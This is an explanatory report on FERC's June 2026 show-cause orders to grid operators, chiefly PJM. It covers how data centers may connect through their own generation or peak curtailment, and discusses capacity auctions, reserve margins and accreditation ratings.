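# Own Generation and Peak Curtailment for Data Centers under FERC's June 2026 Orders

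## Two kinds of grid shortage and the growth of data centers

Own generation and peak curtailment are two ways to connect a data center to an electric grid with little spare capacity. With own generation, the data center builds or contracts for new power supply, on its site or elsewhere, to match its demand. With peak curtailment, the data center must draw less power from the grid, but only during the hours of highest demand. Both became central to US electricity policy on 18 June 2026, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large power users.

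FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) asks PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, for optional services for users willing to limit their draw, clear terms for power plants that serve large users nearby, and a report on future supply. It does not require data centers to build anything, so the June 2026 orders are wrongly described, for PJM, when people sum them up as "bring your own power or cut demand at peaks", as they often do. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that included a rule for curtailing data centers without matching new supply.

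A grid may lack wires in one place or power plants across a region. Whether a data center's own generation or curtailment helps depends on the type of shortage, because a remedy for one may not relieve the other.

### Who runs the grid and who regulates it

Power plants feed high-voltage transmission lines, which carry electricity to the local networks that reach customers. Transmission owners, mostly utilities, own these lines. A grid operator directs the flow over them, runs the wholesale markets in which generators sell power, and plans the expansion of the transmission network. PJM is the grid operator for 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia.

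A data center usually deals with its utility, not with PJM. The utility or another supplier is the "eligible customer" that takes transmission service on the data center's behalf. It either applies to PJM for new service or, if it already has service for its whole network of customers, notifies PJM that it is adding a load (anything that consumes power). FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts (MW), connected above 69 kilovolts and not co-located with a generator. Fifty megawatts would supply tens of thousands of homes.

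The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, so it approves PJM's tariff, the document that sets the grid operator's services, charges and conditions. States regulate retail sales and local distribution, and they decide on the planning and siting of power plants. Some states have left much of the planning to the market. The Pennsylvania PUC, that state's utility regulator, must by law ensure that the companies that deliver power provide reliable service. But since the state separated generation from delivery, it has relied for generation on PJM's markets, which FERC regulates. A state regulator can therefore be accountable to residents for reliability without controlling which plants get built. FERC controls the market rules but has no power to order a plant's construction. A requirement that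 each data center bring its own supply would involve both federal and state authority.

### Wires at a place, power plants in a region

A transmission shortage is local. The lines and transformers around a site can carry only so much power, and planners must leave enough spare capacity for the remaining lines to carry the load when one fails. A network upgrade, meaning new or improved transmission equipment, fixes the shortage. A generation shortage is regional. It occurs when all the region's plants together cannot meet demand in the tightest hours, such as on a hot July evening or a freezing January morning. Either new supply or lower demand in those hours can fix it. A region with enough supply and demand reduction to get through those hours has what the industry calls resource adequacy.

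A hypothetical town has a peak demand of 250 MW and two lines of 300 MW each. If one line fails, the other can carry the whole town with 50 MW to spare. A new 200 MW data center raises the peak to 450 MW. Losing a line would then leave the town 150 MW short, even if power plants elsewhere sat idle. A third 300 MW line would fix this, because the two lines left after a failure could carry 600 MW.

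Suppose, though, that the region had only just enough generation before the data center came. The third line adds no generation, so the region is still at least 200 MW short on the evening of the year when supply is tightest. A 250 MW plant at the far end of the region would cover that shortage but leave the town's two lines as overloaded as before. A plant inside the town could solve both problems, provided it runs at the right times. Curtailment must also happen at the right times, because a data center that cuts its demand only when the region runs short doesn't help when a local line fails on a mild afternoon.

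Two of PJM's zones are real examples of this. According to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), Dominion's zone in Virginia and Commonwealth Edison's in northern Illinois cannot import as much power as they would need in certain emergencies. Commonwealth Edison's import limit fell by 68% in a year, which PJM attributes to growing load, particularly from data centers, and to changes outside its own region. The limit for an area that includes Baltimore rose by 37% because of transmission upgrades, including a new 500-kilovolt line. The line lets the area draw on more of PJM's existing plants but does not add new ones.

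Transmission service can be firm or non-firm. Firm service is what the grid operator plans for and maintains except in emergencies, while non-firm service is available only when there is spare capacity. In the invented town, the data center might take 50 MW as firm service immediately and the other 150 MW as non-firm, on condition that it drops the 150 MW if a line fails. It could then open before anyone builds the third line, but the region's evening supply would still be tight unless the conditions also required the data center to cut its use then. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for part of the central United States, has a temporary service for both kinds of shortage, which FERC accepted on 5 June 2026. Under it, a large load can receive non-firm service for up to seven years while its supplier secures enough generation, completes the network upgrades, or does both.

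### Peak demand, reserve margin and the capacity market

Storing electricity on a large scale is still expensive, so a region needs enough plants to meet demand in its highest hour, even if many of them stand idle the rest of the year. DiGangi (2026), in *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*, gives PJM's record demand as 165,563 MW, averaged over one hour in the summer of 2006. On 2 July 2026, PJM expected that demand might pass that record, and it had approval to curtail data centers and other large loads as a last resort.

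Plants break down and forecasts can be wrong, so PJM also wants a reserve. The reserve margin is the amount by which installed capacity exceeds the forecast peak, as a percentage of that peak. PJM sets its target so that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. For the year starting in June 2028, the target is 20%, which means about 199,000 MW of rated capacity for a forecast peak of 165,954 MW. PJM buys accredited capacity, which is the portion of rated capacity it counts on in the tightest hours. This portion averages about 78% across all its resources, so the 199,000 MW becomes a "reliability requirement" of 156,013 MW, which is below the forecast peak only because it is measured in accredited capacity.

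PJM buys most of the capacity at auction. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) describes the capacity market as a way to procure enough capacity, at a reasonable cost, to run the grid reliably. Sellers promise to be available in a future year and are paid for this on top of what they earn from selling energy. Customers who promise to reduce their demand can also sell capacity. At the latest price, $325 per MW per day, a plant with 500 MW of accredited capacity would earn about $59 million a year for being available. Utilities that choose to secure their own capacity stay outside the auction, but PJM counts their plants toward the total.

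### The forecast and the auctions

In August 2025 PJM's board expected the region's peak to grow by 32 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) from 2024 to 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centers. The total increase is nearly a fifth of the 2006 record. Growth is very uneven. AES Ohio, a utility around Dayton, told FERC that it expected more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, enough to nearly triple its peak.

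PJM has since lowered its forecast for the near term and raised it for later years. The forecast that PJM (2026) published in January lowered the 2028 peak by 4,414 MW and, by FERC's account, the 2030 peak by only 875 MW. Part of the cut came from updated assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy. The rest came from stricter vetting of data centers, which now count in the near-term years only if they have a signed commitment, such as a service or construction agreement. PJM expects the summer peak to grow by 3.6% a year, up from 3.1% in the previous forecast, and reach 222,106 MW in 2036.

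Total energy use grows faster still, at 5.3% a year, because data centers draw power steadily around the clock. According to *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (Souder, 2026), this is shrinking the periods of low demand in spring and fall. PJM, where Souder directs system operations, has long relied on these mild-weather periods to let owners shut down plants and lines for maintenance.

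The forecast shortage has now appeared in PJM's two most recent auctions, the first in its history in which the region as a whole fell short. In December 2025, PJM (2025) announced that the auction for 2027/2028 had cleared 6.6 GW short of its reliability standard, a gap it later restated as 6,516 MW. On 14 July 2026, PJM (2026) announced a slightly larger shortfall for 2028/2029. It had secured 149,182 MW, including the utilities outside the auction, which was 6,831 MW below the requirement. The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

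| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Target reserve margin | Reserve margin obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

The last three prices are at a cap that PJM agreed with the governors of its states and FERC. PJM concedes that a cap can discourage investment and so reduce supply. In the July auction, though, the cap had little effect on the shortage. Sellers offered 139,595 MW and PJM bought 138,318 MW, but buying everything offered would still have left it about 5,550 MW short. Because the whole region was short and the price was at its cap, every zone cleared at the same price. Developers therefore could not use price differences to decide where to build, as they normally can when a zone that cannot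 import enough pays more than its neighbors.

PJM describes the result as slimmer reserves and greater risk, which does not necessarily mean blackouts in 2028. For this winter, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Winter Outlook* (2026) puts operational capacity at 182,426 MW against an expected peak of about 147,500 MW. The risk is greater in later years. In the worst case of a study for the Pennsylvania regulator, supply falls short on more than 13 days a year, compared with PJM's standard of one day in ten years, as DiGangi reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (2026).

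The shortage is open to question because its size depends directly on the peak forecast. Under PJM's formula, a 2028/2029 forecast about 7,300 MW lower would have eliminated the July shortfall without any new plants. When PJM lowered its summer 2027 forecast by about 4 GW, that year's shortfall shrank to about 2.6 GW, according to Utility Dive. The July shortfall is harder to dismiss because PJM had already applied the stricter vetting to the forecast behind it.

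Utilities have nonetheless lowered their numbers again. PJM postponed a "backstop" purchase of new supply planned for the autumn after FERC approved only part of the plan (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). The first target was 6,800 MW. After the utilities' cuts, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought 630 MW might be enough (Howland, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026).

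The next regular auction, for 2029/2030, is due in December 2026. PJM's inputs include a forecast peak of 171,916 MW, about 6,000 MW above the previous auction's, and a requirement of 158,712 MW. State ratepayer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor want PJM to delay the auction until it has removed data centers from the forecast. They argue that going ahead threatens reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily, as Howland reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). For the next long-term forecast, due in January 2027, utilities had to ask their large customers whether they had filed duplicate requests elsewhere, a known cause of double-counting, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

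### Why data centers arrive before plants and lines

A data center is a large building full of fairly standard equipment, so a developer with a site and a permit can often finish one in about two years. PJM has no queue for loads. The utility studies the local connection and reports the new demand.

Before a power plant can connect, PJM has to study how it would affect the network, and those studies have had a long backlog. PJM is still working through requests that developers filed between April 2018 and September 2021. It plans to complete the agreements for the last group in February 2027, so some applicants will have waited more than five years for an agreement to connect, not counting any construction afterward. In June 2026 FERC approved a temporary fast track for up to ten large projects a year. PJM expects those projects to reach an agreement about 10 months after submitting a complete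 application. Supporters of the track say plants could be running within 36 months, but even that is slower than building a data center.

The auction calendar has made this worse. PJM normally buys capacity more than three years before it is needed, which gives a winning developer some time to build. But it held the December 2025 auction only about 18 months ahead and the July 2026 one about 23 months ahead. Only 525 MW of the capacity that cleared in July came from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, while coal capacity fell by 2,941 MW, mainly because plants retired or switched to gas.

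Transmission lines face delays too, because each one crosses the land of many owners, often in more than one state, and needs permission along the whole route. Late transmission upgrades significantly affected the import limits of Dominion's zone and much of the Mid-Atlantic in the July auction. Transmission is also expensive. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in Dominion's zone, most of it from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

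## What the June 2026 orders say and whom they bind

In a January 2026 statement, the White House and the governors of PJM's states said, more directly than FERC did in June, that a data center should bring its own power or cut its demand. The PJM order imposes its duties on PJM and the region's transmission owners, which must answer for gaps in their tariff.

### Where the expectation came from

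On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for national rules on connecting large loads to the transmission system. The Department of Energy Organization Act lets the Secretary propose rules to FERC, but FERC decides what to do with them. Wright's proposal was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to gather comments before it drafts a rule. The law firm McGuireWoods counts 14 principles in the notice.

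The proposal covered loads above 20 MW and favored faster treatment for those that agreed to be curtailed. It also called for studying loads and generators together because, as FERC recounts, a large load near a new plant could reduce the network upgrades that either would need alone. Loads could connect sooner by bringing their own generation or accepting curtailment, but the proposal required neither.

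On 16 January 2026, governors from all 13 PJM states met the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and issued a set of principles. They called on PJM to hold a "backstop" auction by September 2026 that would give new power plants 15 years of price certainty. Suppliers would bear the cost if they served new data centers that had neither secured their own new capacity nor agreed to be curtailable. The principles are probably the closest source for the "bring your own power or cut demand" summary, but they also allowed a data center to do neither and have its supplier pay for plants that PJM bought. They were only a political request, since PJM cannot change its tariff without FERC.

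PJM's board published its own decisions on the same day. It wanted a voluntary path called "Bring Your Own New Generation" and a faster connection track for plants that offset large loads. It also wanted a mandatory connect-and-manage rule, under which some new large loads, including data centers, would curtail before PJM called on customers it pays to reduce demand. That rule led to the plan that FERC mostly rejected in October.

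In March 2026, technology companies signed the President's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to shield retail customers from higher electricity prices. FERC wrote that it was encouraged by the pledge but did not make it a rule.

### What FERC ordered and what it only suggested

In April 2026 FERC committed to act on the Secretary's proposal by the end of June. On 18 June the commissioners voted unanimously to issue six show-cause orders, according to Power Magazine's *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Rewrite Large-Load*.

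The orders rest on section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets FERC replace part of a tariff only after it finds the existing terms unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. A show-cause order opens such a case. In the PJM order, FERC made only a preliminary finding that the tariff "appears" to fail this test. PJM may try to rebut that finding, and the tariff did not change on 18 June. FERC made the same kind of finding in each of the other five orders, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

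PJM and its transmission owners could either defend the tariff or explain which changes would fix it. FERC "strongly" encouraged them to file their own changes under section 205 of the Act. This route has an advantage for them because FERC must judge whether a section 205 proposal is just and reasonable, not whether it is the best one available. If a section 206 case runs to its end, FERC decides the replacement.

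| Matter in the PJM order | Status | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the tariff or explain how to fix it | Ordered, within 60 days | PJM and transmission owners |
| Report on adequate generation | Ordered, within 30 days | PJM |
| Definition, studies and operating rules for large loads | Preliminary finding that the tariff lacks them | PJM and transmission owners, in their answer |
| Services for flexible large loads | Preliminary finding that the tariff lacks them | PJM and transmission owners, in their answer |
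| Connection process for plants serving nearby loads | Preliminary finding that the tariff lacks it | PJM and transmission owners, in their answer |
| Tariff changes under section 205 | Strongly encouraged | PJM and transmission owners |
| New proposals for securing supply | Strongly encouraged | PJM |
| Data centers building supply or cutting demand at peaks | Not required | Nobody |

FERC's finding matters even though it is preliminary. Commissioner David LaCerte warned PJM that FERC would dictate the solution if PJM's filings fell short. PJM can reject FERC's suggestions, but it must then persuade FERC that its tariff works without them or offer something else that meets the concern.

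### The 50 MW line and the rules for every large load

FERC suggested a threshold of 50 MW, compared with the Secretary's 20 MW. FERC drew the figure from comments on the October proposal. The Nebraska Power Review Board and New Mexico's utility regulator proposed 50 MW, the Michigan utility DTE favored a figure between 50 and 100 MW, and the Illinois attorney general supported either 20 or 50 MW. PJM may propose a different definition to suit its network.

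The suggested definition covers only new customers, not existing data centers. It counts the peak of a whole site even if the site has several grid connections, which would stop a 120 MW campus from passing as three 40 MW customers. It excludes co-located loads because FERC is dealing with those in a separate PJM case that it began in February 2025.

For loads above the threshold, FERC wants a clear application process and a study lasting no more than 60 to 90 days. Applicants would pay a non-refundable fee, meet requirements that grow stricter as the study advances, and disclose any similar pending requests for the same large load customer. FERC also raised cost recovery agreements, which would require the customer taking transmission service to cover costs if a data center fails to appear.

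Paragraph 64, on operating requirements, is the closest the order comes to compulsory curtailment. FERC is concerned that PJM's tariff does not require equipment, paid for by the transmission customer, that can disconnect large loads remotely when the grid's reliability requires it. This would apply to all large loads, including those that had paid for firm service. FERC's example is an emergency in which transmission equipment might be damaged, and it did not propose that PJM routinely disconnect loads during hours of high demand. The same paragraph mentions hourly demand forecasts, limits on how fast a load may rise or fall, and "ride-through" rules, which keep a load connected during brief disturbances.

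### Flexible service, nearby plants and the supply report

Paragraphs 85 to 87 deal with data centers that are, in FERC's words, "willing and able" to limit their draw. The choice is the customer's, though a data center that declines may have to wait for new lines. PJM's existing services, including ordinary firm network service, remain "just and reasonable options" for flexible loads too, but FERC objects that PJM offers nothing else. FERC had already ordered new services for co-located loads: temporary non-firm service during the construction of network upgrades, and permanent service up to a contract demand. In June it asked why flexible loads elsewhere on the grid should not have them as well.

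FERC justifies these services mainly by the network upgrades they could avoid or postpone, so they are aimed first at a shortage of transmission capacity. The June order does not settle whether flexible loads that are not co-located would also have to cut back when the region is short of generation.

Paragraphs 88 to 101 cover power plants built to serve a large load nearby. The rights here would belong to the plant's developer, which is the party that applies to connect. Eolian, an energy developer, told FERC that PJM's studies had ignored the load expected around one of its projects. It said the studies called for overly costly upgrades, which led to the cancellation of a plant that could have served its neighbors. FERC preliminarily finds that PJM lacks a process for plants whose developers commit to limiting output, for example by matching the hourly demand of the nearby load. Such a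 plant should burden the wider network less, so it may need fewer upgrades and connect sooner.

The orders make own generation easier but don't require it. FERC also reaffirmed the states' authority over power plants, so a federal requirement to build them would probably be hard to defend. FERC asked PJM whether data centers' own plants could sell in the capacity market and how PJM would accredit them. Until those questions are answered, a data center can't know how much a plant next door would count toward the region's supply.

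Paragraphs 102 to 104 address the regional shortage most directly. FERC wrote that PJM's efforts to secure enough supply "may fall short" as old plants retire. It listed the voluntary generation path, connect-and-manage and the backstop purchase among those efforts, but did not endorse their terms or make them binding. It required PJM to report on the status of its proposals, the dates of coming votes and filings, and any other work to add capacity faster. FERC set no target in megawatts, so the order's weakest demand concerns the shortage, the main problem that own generation is supposed to solve.

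### How the orders reach a data center

The PJM order names PJM and the region's transmission owners, except for five that are not public utilities under the Act, including the cities of Cleveland and Hamilton, Ohio, and the East Kentucky Power Cooperative. PJM must answer for those five owners' parts of the tariff.

The results would generally affect a data center indirectly, through its utility. If FERC eventually approves a remote-disconnect rule, for example, the rule would appear in the transmission service agreement between PJM and the utility. The utility would then need terms in its own contract with the data center to carry out the rule, and states regulate those retail terms. However, where state law or a utility's voluntary offer lets a retail customer buy transmission service separately, the data center can be the eligible customer itself, and the tariff's duties would apply to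 it directly.

FERC also tried to protect deals already under way. It called the reforms "prospective" and told PJM to give companies a reasonable time to finish agreements that are close to completion. The orders should therefore affect a data center with a signed agreement less than one that is still looking for a site.

### What the five commissioners expected of data centers

All five commissioners wrote separate concurrences to the PJM order. Where they expect something of data centers, they mostly expect payment.

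David Rosner came closest to endorsing own generation. He wrote that "we must create incentives" for it and that the orders make it faster and more efficient. "Incentive" accurately describes what the order contains. He was firmer on costs, writing that data centers had committed to paying their own way and that cost recovery agreements were a step toward making sure they did.

LaCerte expected PJM to make its proposals fit with state efforts to carry out the March pledge, so that large loads cover the costs of their integration. He also asked state regulators to check that their own rates protect other customers. Lindsay See likewise wanted the customers who cause or benefit from grid upgrades to pay for them, and stressed that many decisions about large loads belong to the states.

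Judy Chang was the most cautious. She did not want FERC to rely on voluntary commitments that might not protect customers well enough. She also called the flexible services a "fundamental paradigm shift" from how the country has sold transmission for three decades. In her view, they could make better use of the grid but also mean running it "tighter", with more reliance on batteries, backup resources and load controls in stressed hours. She asked for evidence from each region before FERC extends the services. Her doubt is reasonable, since a promise to cut demand is useful only if the equipment works on the few days when the grid needs it.

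The chairman, Laura Swett, wrote almost entirely about procedure and set no expectation for data centers at all.

### Why six orders instead of one national rule

Swett gave two reasons for avoiding a single rule. First, the regions differ in their markets, in how they divide work between grid operators and transmission owners, and in how much progress they have made on large loads. Second, a rule would have taken longer, because FERC would have had to propose it, gather comments, issue a final version, handle requests for rehearing and then review each region's compliance. She cited a rule on connecting generators that FERC began in July 2021, whose compliance process was still unfinished in June 2026, and a rule on small energy resources proposed in 2016, whose compliance process could be considered complete only in May 2026. She added that a rule on large loads would not necessarily take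 as long.

No commissioner objected to this choice, but some commenters on the October proposal, including Google, the utility group AEP and the data center developer Crusoe, had urged nationwide rules for plants near large loads, modeled on a process at SPP. State regulators worried instead that FERC would take over matters that belong to them. Chang wrote that the orders do not pursue the broad claim of federal authority in the Secretary's proposal. FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators and transmission owners study transmission service for large loads, and left retail sales and data center siting to the states. It did not rule out claiming more authority, and LaCerte said he was ready to play "jurisdictional hardball".

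The choice also has drawbacks. By Swett's figures, the six regions cover nearly two-thirds of the load subject to rates under FERC's jurisdiction, which leaves out about a third. Gravel2Gavel's *FERC Issues Show-Cause Orders* points out that the gap includes much of the West and Southwest, where data center construction is growing fast. Swett encouraged utilities there to file proposals voluntarily and did not rule out a later national rule. Chang noted that Section 206 cases restrict private contact between commissioners and interested parties, including state regulators, so FERC cannot consult them informally as it could when writing a rule.

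### How the other five orders differ

FERC's summary of the six orders lists five categories of reform: application and study processes, cost shifting and transparency, co-location and generation behind the customer's meter, services for flexible loads, and a process for plants serving nearby loads. None of them requires data centers to bring their own power or cut demand. The order to PJM differs mainly on co-location, because of the separate proceeding. The order to the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers much of the central United States, includes co-location, according to the outline in the Organization of MISO States' *FERC Show Cause Order to MISO* (2026).

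The regions start from different positions. FERC singles out SPP for its fast study processes for large loads and the plants that serve them, but still issued it an order. California's grid operator doesn't offer the traditional transmission services that PJM's tariff is built on, so flexible services copied from PJM would probably need a different form there. In New York, a study of a new large load takes about nine months and does not formally consider resource adequacy, meaning whether the region will have enough power to serve it, according to Barclay Damon's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Issues Show Cause Orders Regarding Large Load Interconnection*.

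### The timetable

The 30-day deadline for the supply reports fell on a Saturday, and ISO New England's *Informational Report* (2026) is dated the following Monday, 20 July. Answers on the tariffs were due on 17 August, and other parties then had 30 days to respond.

A grid operator preparing its own section 205 filing could ask FERC to pause the case for up to 90 days. The request had to describe the planned filing and say when the operator would submit it. *FERC Show Cause Order* (Runge and Czepiel 2026) gives 3 August as the deadline for New England's request and 16 November as the latest date a pause could end. FERC warned that it would not grant pauses "reflexively" and would look with "great disfavor" on attempts to extend them.

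New York's operator did so in some detail. It planned committee votes in mid-October and a final presentation to its management committee on 28 October, according to FERC's order on the request (FERC, 2026). Its proposals were to include operating requirements for large loads and a process for studying the plants that serve them. New England's operator received a 90-day pause on 14 August and filed its proposed tariff changes on 13 November, according to ISO New England's *Large Loads Integration Key Project*.

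Under the PJM order, the earliest date from which FERC could order refunds is the day the notice of the case appeared in the Federal Register. The order sets no date for FERC's final decision.

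## How own generation and curtailment protect reliability

A new data center adds to the need for power plants only if it draws from the grid in the few hours when the region's supply is tightest. If it reliably cuts its demand in those hours, it can run for the rest of the year on existing plants that would otherwise be partly idle. If it can't, it can bring enough new capacity to cover its demand and a share of the region's reserve, which leaves the balance between supply and demand unchanged. How well either approach works depends on which hours are tightest and how much a gas plant, a battery or a promised cut in demand provides in them.

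### Which hours are tight

US grids have a lot of idle capacity in an average hour. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) compared average and peak demand in 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal in each area. Average demand ranged from 43% to 61% of the peak.

PJM's limit of one shortage day in ten years is a loss-of-load expectation of 0.1. Loss-of-load expectation is the average number of days per year on which supply falls short. A day counts once whether the region is 10 MW short for one hour or 10,000 MW short for twelve. E3 (2025), a consultancy that PJM hired to review its methods, lists two other measures that capture the difference. Loss-of-load hours are the hours of shortage per year, and expected unserved energy is the megawatt-hours that the grid fails to deliver.

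PJM estimates all three by simulation. Graf's *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM* describes how PJM combines 31 years of weather, 13 load scenarios and 100 random draws of plant performance into 40,300 simulated years. PJM then raises or lowers the region's peak demand until shortages occur on 0.1 days per year. That peak is the highest the assumed fleet of plants can serve within the limit.

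*Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)* (Rocha-Garrido, 2026) reports simulations for the 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 auctions that produced 0.35 to 0.38 loss-of-load hours and roughly 1,800 to 2,200 MWh of unserved energy a year. With an expected 0.1 shortage days a year, a typical shortage day has three and a half to four hours of shortage, with an average gap of more than 5,000 MW. A data center that can cut its demand for only two hours would cover about half of such an event.

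Although PJM's record demand came in summer, most of its shortage risk is in winter, and the winter share is growing. Rocha-Garrido gives three reasons: data centers are growing so fast that they use more power in January than they did the previous summer, more homes heat with electricity, and rooftop solar lowers summer peaks but hardly affects winter ones. The name "peak curtailment" is slightly misleading in PJM, because a data center that cut its demand only in the highest hours of July would not reduce the larger winter risk.

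### How PJM accredits plants, batteries and demand cuts

PJM accredits capacity by comparing it with "perfect capacity", an imaginary plant that never fails. It adds a small amount of perfect capacity to the simulated grid and records the drop in unserved energy. It then repeats the test with the same amount of another resource, such as four-hour batteries. If the batteries achieve 57% of that drop, PJM counts every 100 MW of them as 57 MW of capacity. The industry calls this percentage the effective load carrying capability, or ELCC.

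The ratings below for the next auction come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*. The later ratings come from PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29*. These later ratings are non-binding estimates that rely on a vendor's forecast of which plants will open and close.

| Resource | 2029/2030 | 2032/2033 | 2042/2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
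| Gas plant, combined cycle | 75% | 74% | 75% |
| Gas turbine, gas only | 59% | 60% | 71% |
| Gas turbine with a second fuel | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| Battery, 4 hours | 57% | 30% | 19% |
| Battery, 10 hours | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Demand response | 90% | 82% | 75% |

Demand response, in which customers commit to reduce their use when PJM calls, has a higher rating than any of the gas plants in 2029/2030. In its yearly study of reserves, PJM (2025) raised the rating from 69% for the 2026/2027 delivery year to 92% for 2027/2028, mainly because a rule change requires customers to be available around the clock. PJM had previously given them no credit outside a set window of hours. A data center's promise to cut its use is likewise worth much more if it covers every hour.

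PJM rates a resource by testing a small addition of it to the existing mix, so the rating depends on what else is on the grid. The first few batteries can cover the worst hour of an evening, but later ones must cover the hours on either side. A plant or battery that fully matches a data center's demand under today's rating may not do so in ten years, even if it works just as well.

### A worked example

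A hypothetical data center draws a constant 1,000 MW. Its region has a 10% reserve target, measured in accredited capacity, and accredits the data center's planned power plant at 80%.

| | No curtailment | Can cut 300 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Demand in the tightest hours | 1,000 MW | 700 MW |
| Accredited capacity needed, with 10% reserve | 1,100 MW | 770 MW |
| Plant needed at 80% accreditation | 1,375 MW | About 963 MW |

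If the data center can cut 300 MW, the grid needs about 412 MW less plant, because each megawatt of demand also requires a share of the reserve and extra plant to allow for breakdowns. If the data center could cut all 1,000 MW in every hour when supply is tight, it would need no new accredited capacity. Existing plants would still have to produce the energy it uses in all other hours.

In PJM's actual accounting, the 20.4% reserve margin for 2029/2030 applies to rated capacity, and PJM accredits resources at an average of 76.68% of that capacity. Multiplying 1.204 by 0.7668 gives 0.9232, so PJM requires 923 MW of accredited capacity for each 1,000 MW of forecast peak. At the 2029/2030 accreditation ratings, meeting that requirement takes about 1,230 MW of combined-cycle plant, 1,565 MW of gas-only turbines or 1,620 MW of four-hour batteries.

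Even 923 MW may be slightly too little for a data center. A constant load takes away what perfect capacity would add in every hour when supply is tight. By PJM's definition of accreditation, offsetting that load should therefore take about 1,000 MW. The 0.9232 factor suits the region's load as a whole, most of which varies with the weather and the time of day.

PJM could count a data center's 300 MW cut in demand in two ways, with almost the same result. If PJM left the 300 MW out of the forecast peak, it would need 277 MW less accredited capacity. If the data center sold the cut as demand response, PJM would count it as 270 MW of supply.

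### The Duke estimate of room for flexible loads

Norris and his colleagues at Duke University asked how much new load US grids could serve without new power plants if that load could be cut at the right times. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities that cover about 95% of peak demand in the continental United States. For each authority, they treated the highest summer and winter peaks in those years as the most the grid could serve in each season. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above the seasonal limit as curtailment. They searched for the new load at which average curtailment reached a chosen rate.

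The rate is a share of the energy the new load could use in a year, not a share of the hours. A rate of 0.5% is equivalent to a complete shutdown for about 44 of the year's 8,760 hours. Most cuts in the study are partial, so the 0.5% is spread over 177 hours, and the average cut is a quarter of the load's demand.

| Curtailment rate | Equivalent hours of full shutdown | Hours with any cut | Average event | New load, all 22 areas |
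|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 85 | 1.7 hours | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 | 177 | 2.1 hours | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 | 366 | 2.5 hours | 126 GW |
| 5% | 438 | 1,848 | 4.5 hours | 215 GW |

The new load could keep at least half of its demand in 88% of the hours when it is curtailed. Some customers already accept a similar burden. Two California utilities have programs that can interrupt a customer for up to 180 hours a year.

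PJM has the most room for new load of any area, at 13.3 GW, 17.8 GW and 23.6 GW for the three lowest rates. Even if every new data center agreed to the 1% rate, the estimated room would be less than the 30 GW of data center growth that PJM's board expected by 2030.

Norris and colleagues call their work a first-order estimate and warn against concluding that the country needs no new plants or lines. They left out transmission limits and the time plants need to start up or change output. They also say the estimate could be too low, because grids have reserves beyond their highest past demand and a real data center does not draw its maximum in every hour.

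A greater weakness in applying the Duke study to PJM is that it uses high demand as a stand-in for risk. It assumes a fixed limit on what the grid can serve, so a cold morning with moderate demand and many broken plants doesn't count as an event. PJM's simulations include such failures, and their shortage days contain more hours than the study's average event. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that data centers should prepare for cuts longer than the study's two-hour average. The Duke study acknowledges that the riskiest hours are moving away from the peak as wind and solar grow.

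PJM's newer figures still support the idea that own generation and curtailment can protect reliability for the next few years. Rocha-Garrido estimates that the fleet expected for 2029/2030, if all of it takes part in the market, will be 2,693 MW of accredited capacity short of what the forecast requires. That equals about 2,900 MW of peak demand. In theory, the data centers already in the forecast could close the gap by cutting that much demand in every hour when supply is tight.

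Planners can rely on those cuts only if customers must make them. A data center that only expects to cut its use when prices are high still belongs in the peak forecast. In March 2026, the Nicholas Institute (2026), the Duke center that published the study, described load flexibility as a "binding, enforceable commitment" to reduce use when a utility or grid operator directs it. Profeta said the next step was to show how to achieve it in practice.

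### What NERC's assessments add

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, considers the coming winter safer than the coming decade. Skinner reports in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* that NERC put no region at high risk in its winter assessment of 18 November 2026, although it expects demand to rise in 21 of 23 areas. Quebec, Canada's Maritime provinces and parts of the US Southeast are at elevated risk. Walton (2026) reports in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* that parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England could run short if pipelines or transmission lines reach their limits in extreme weather.

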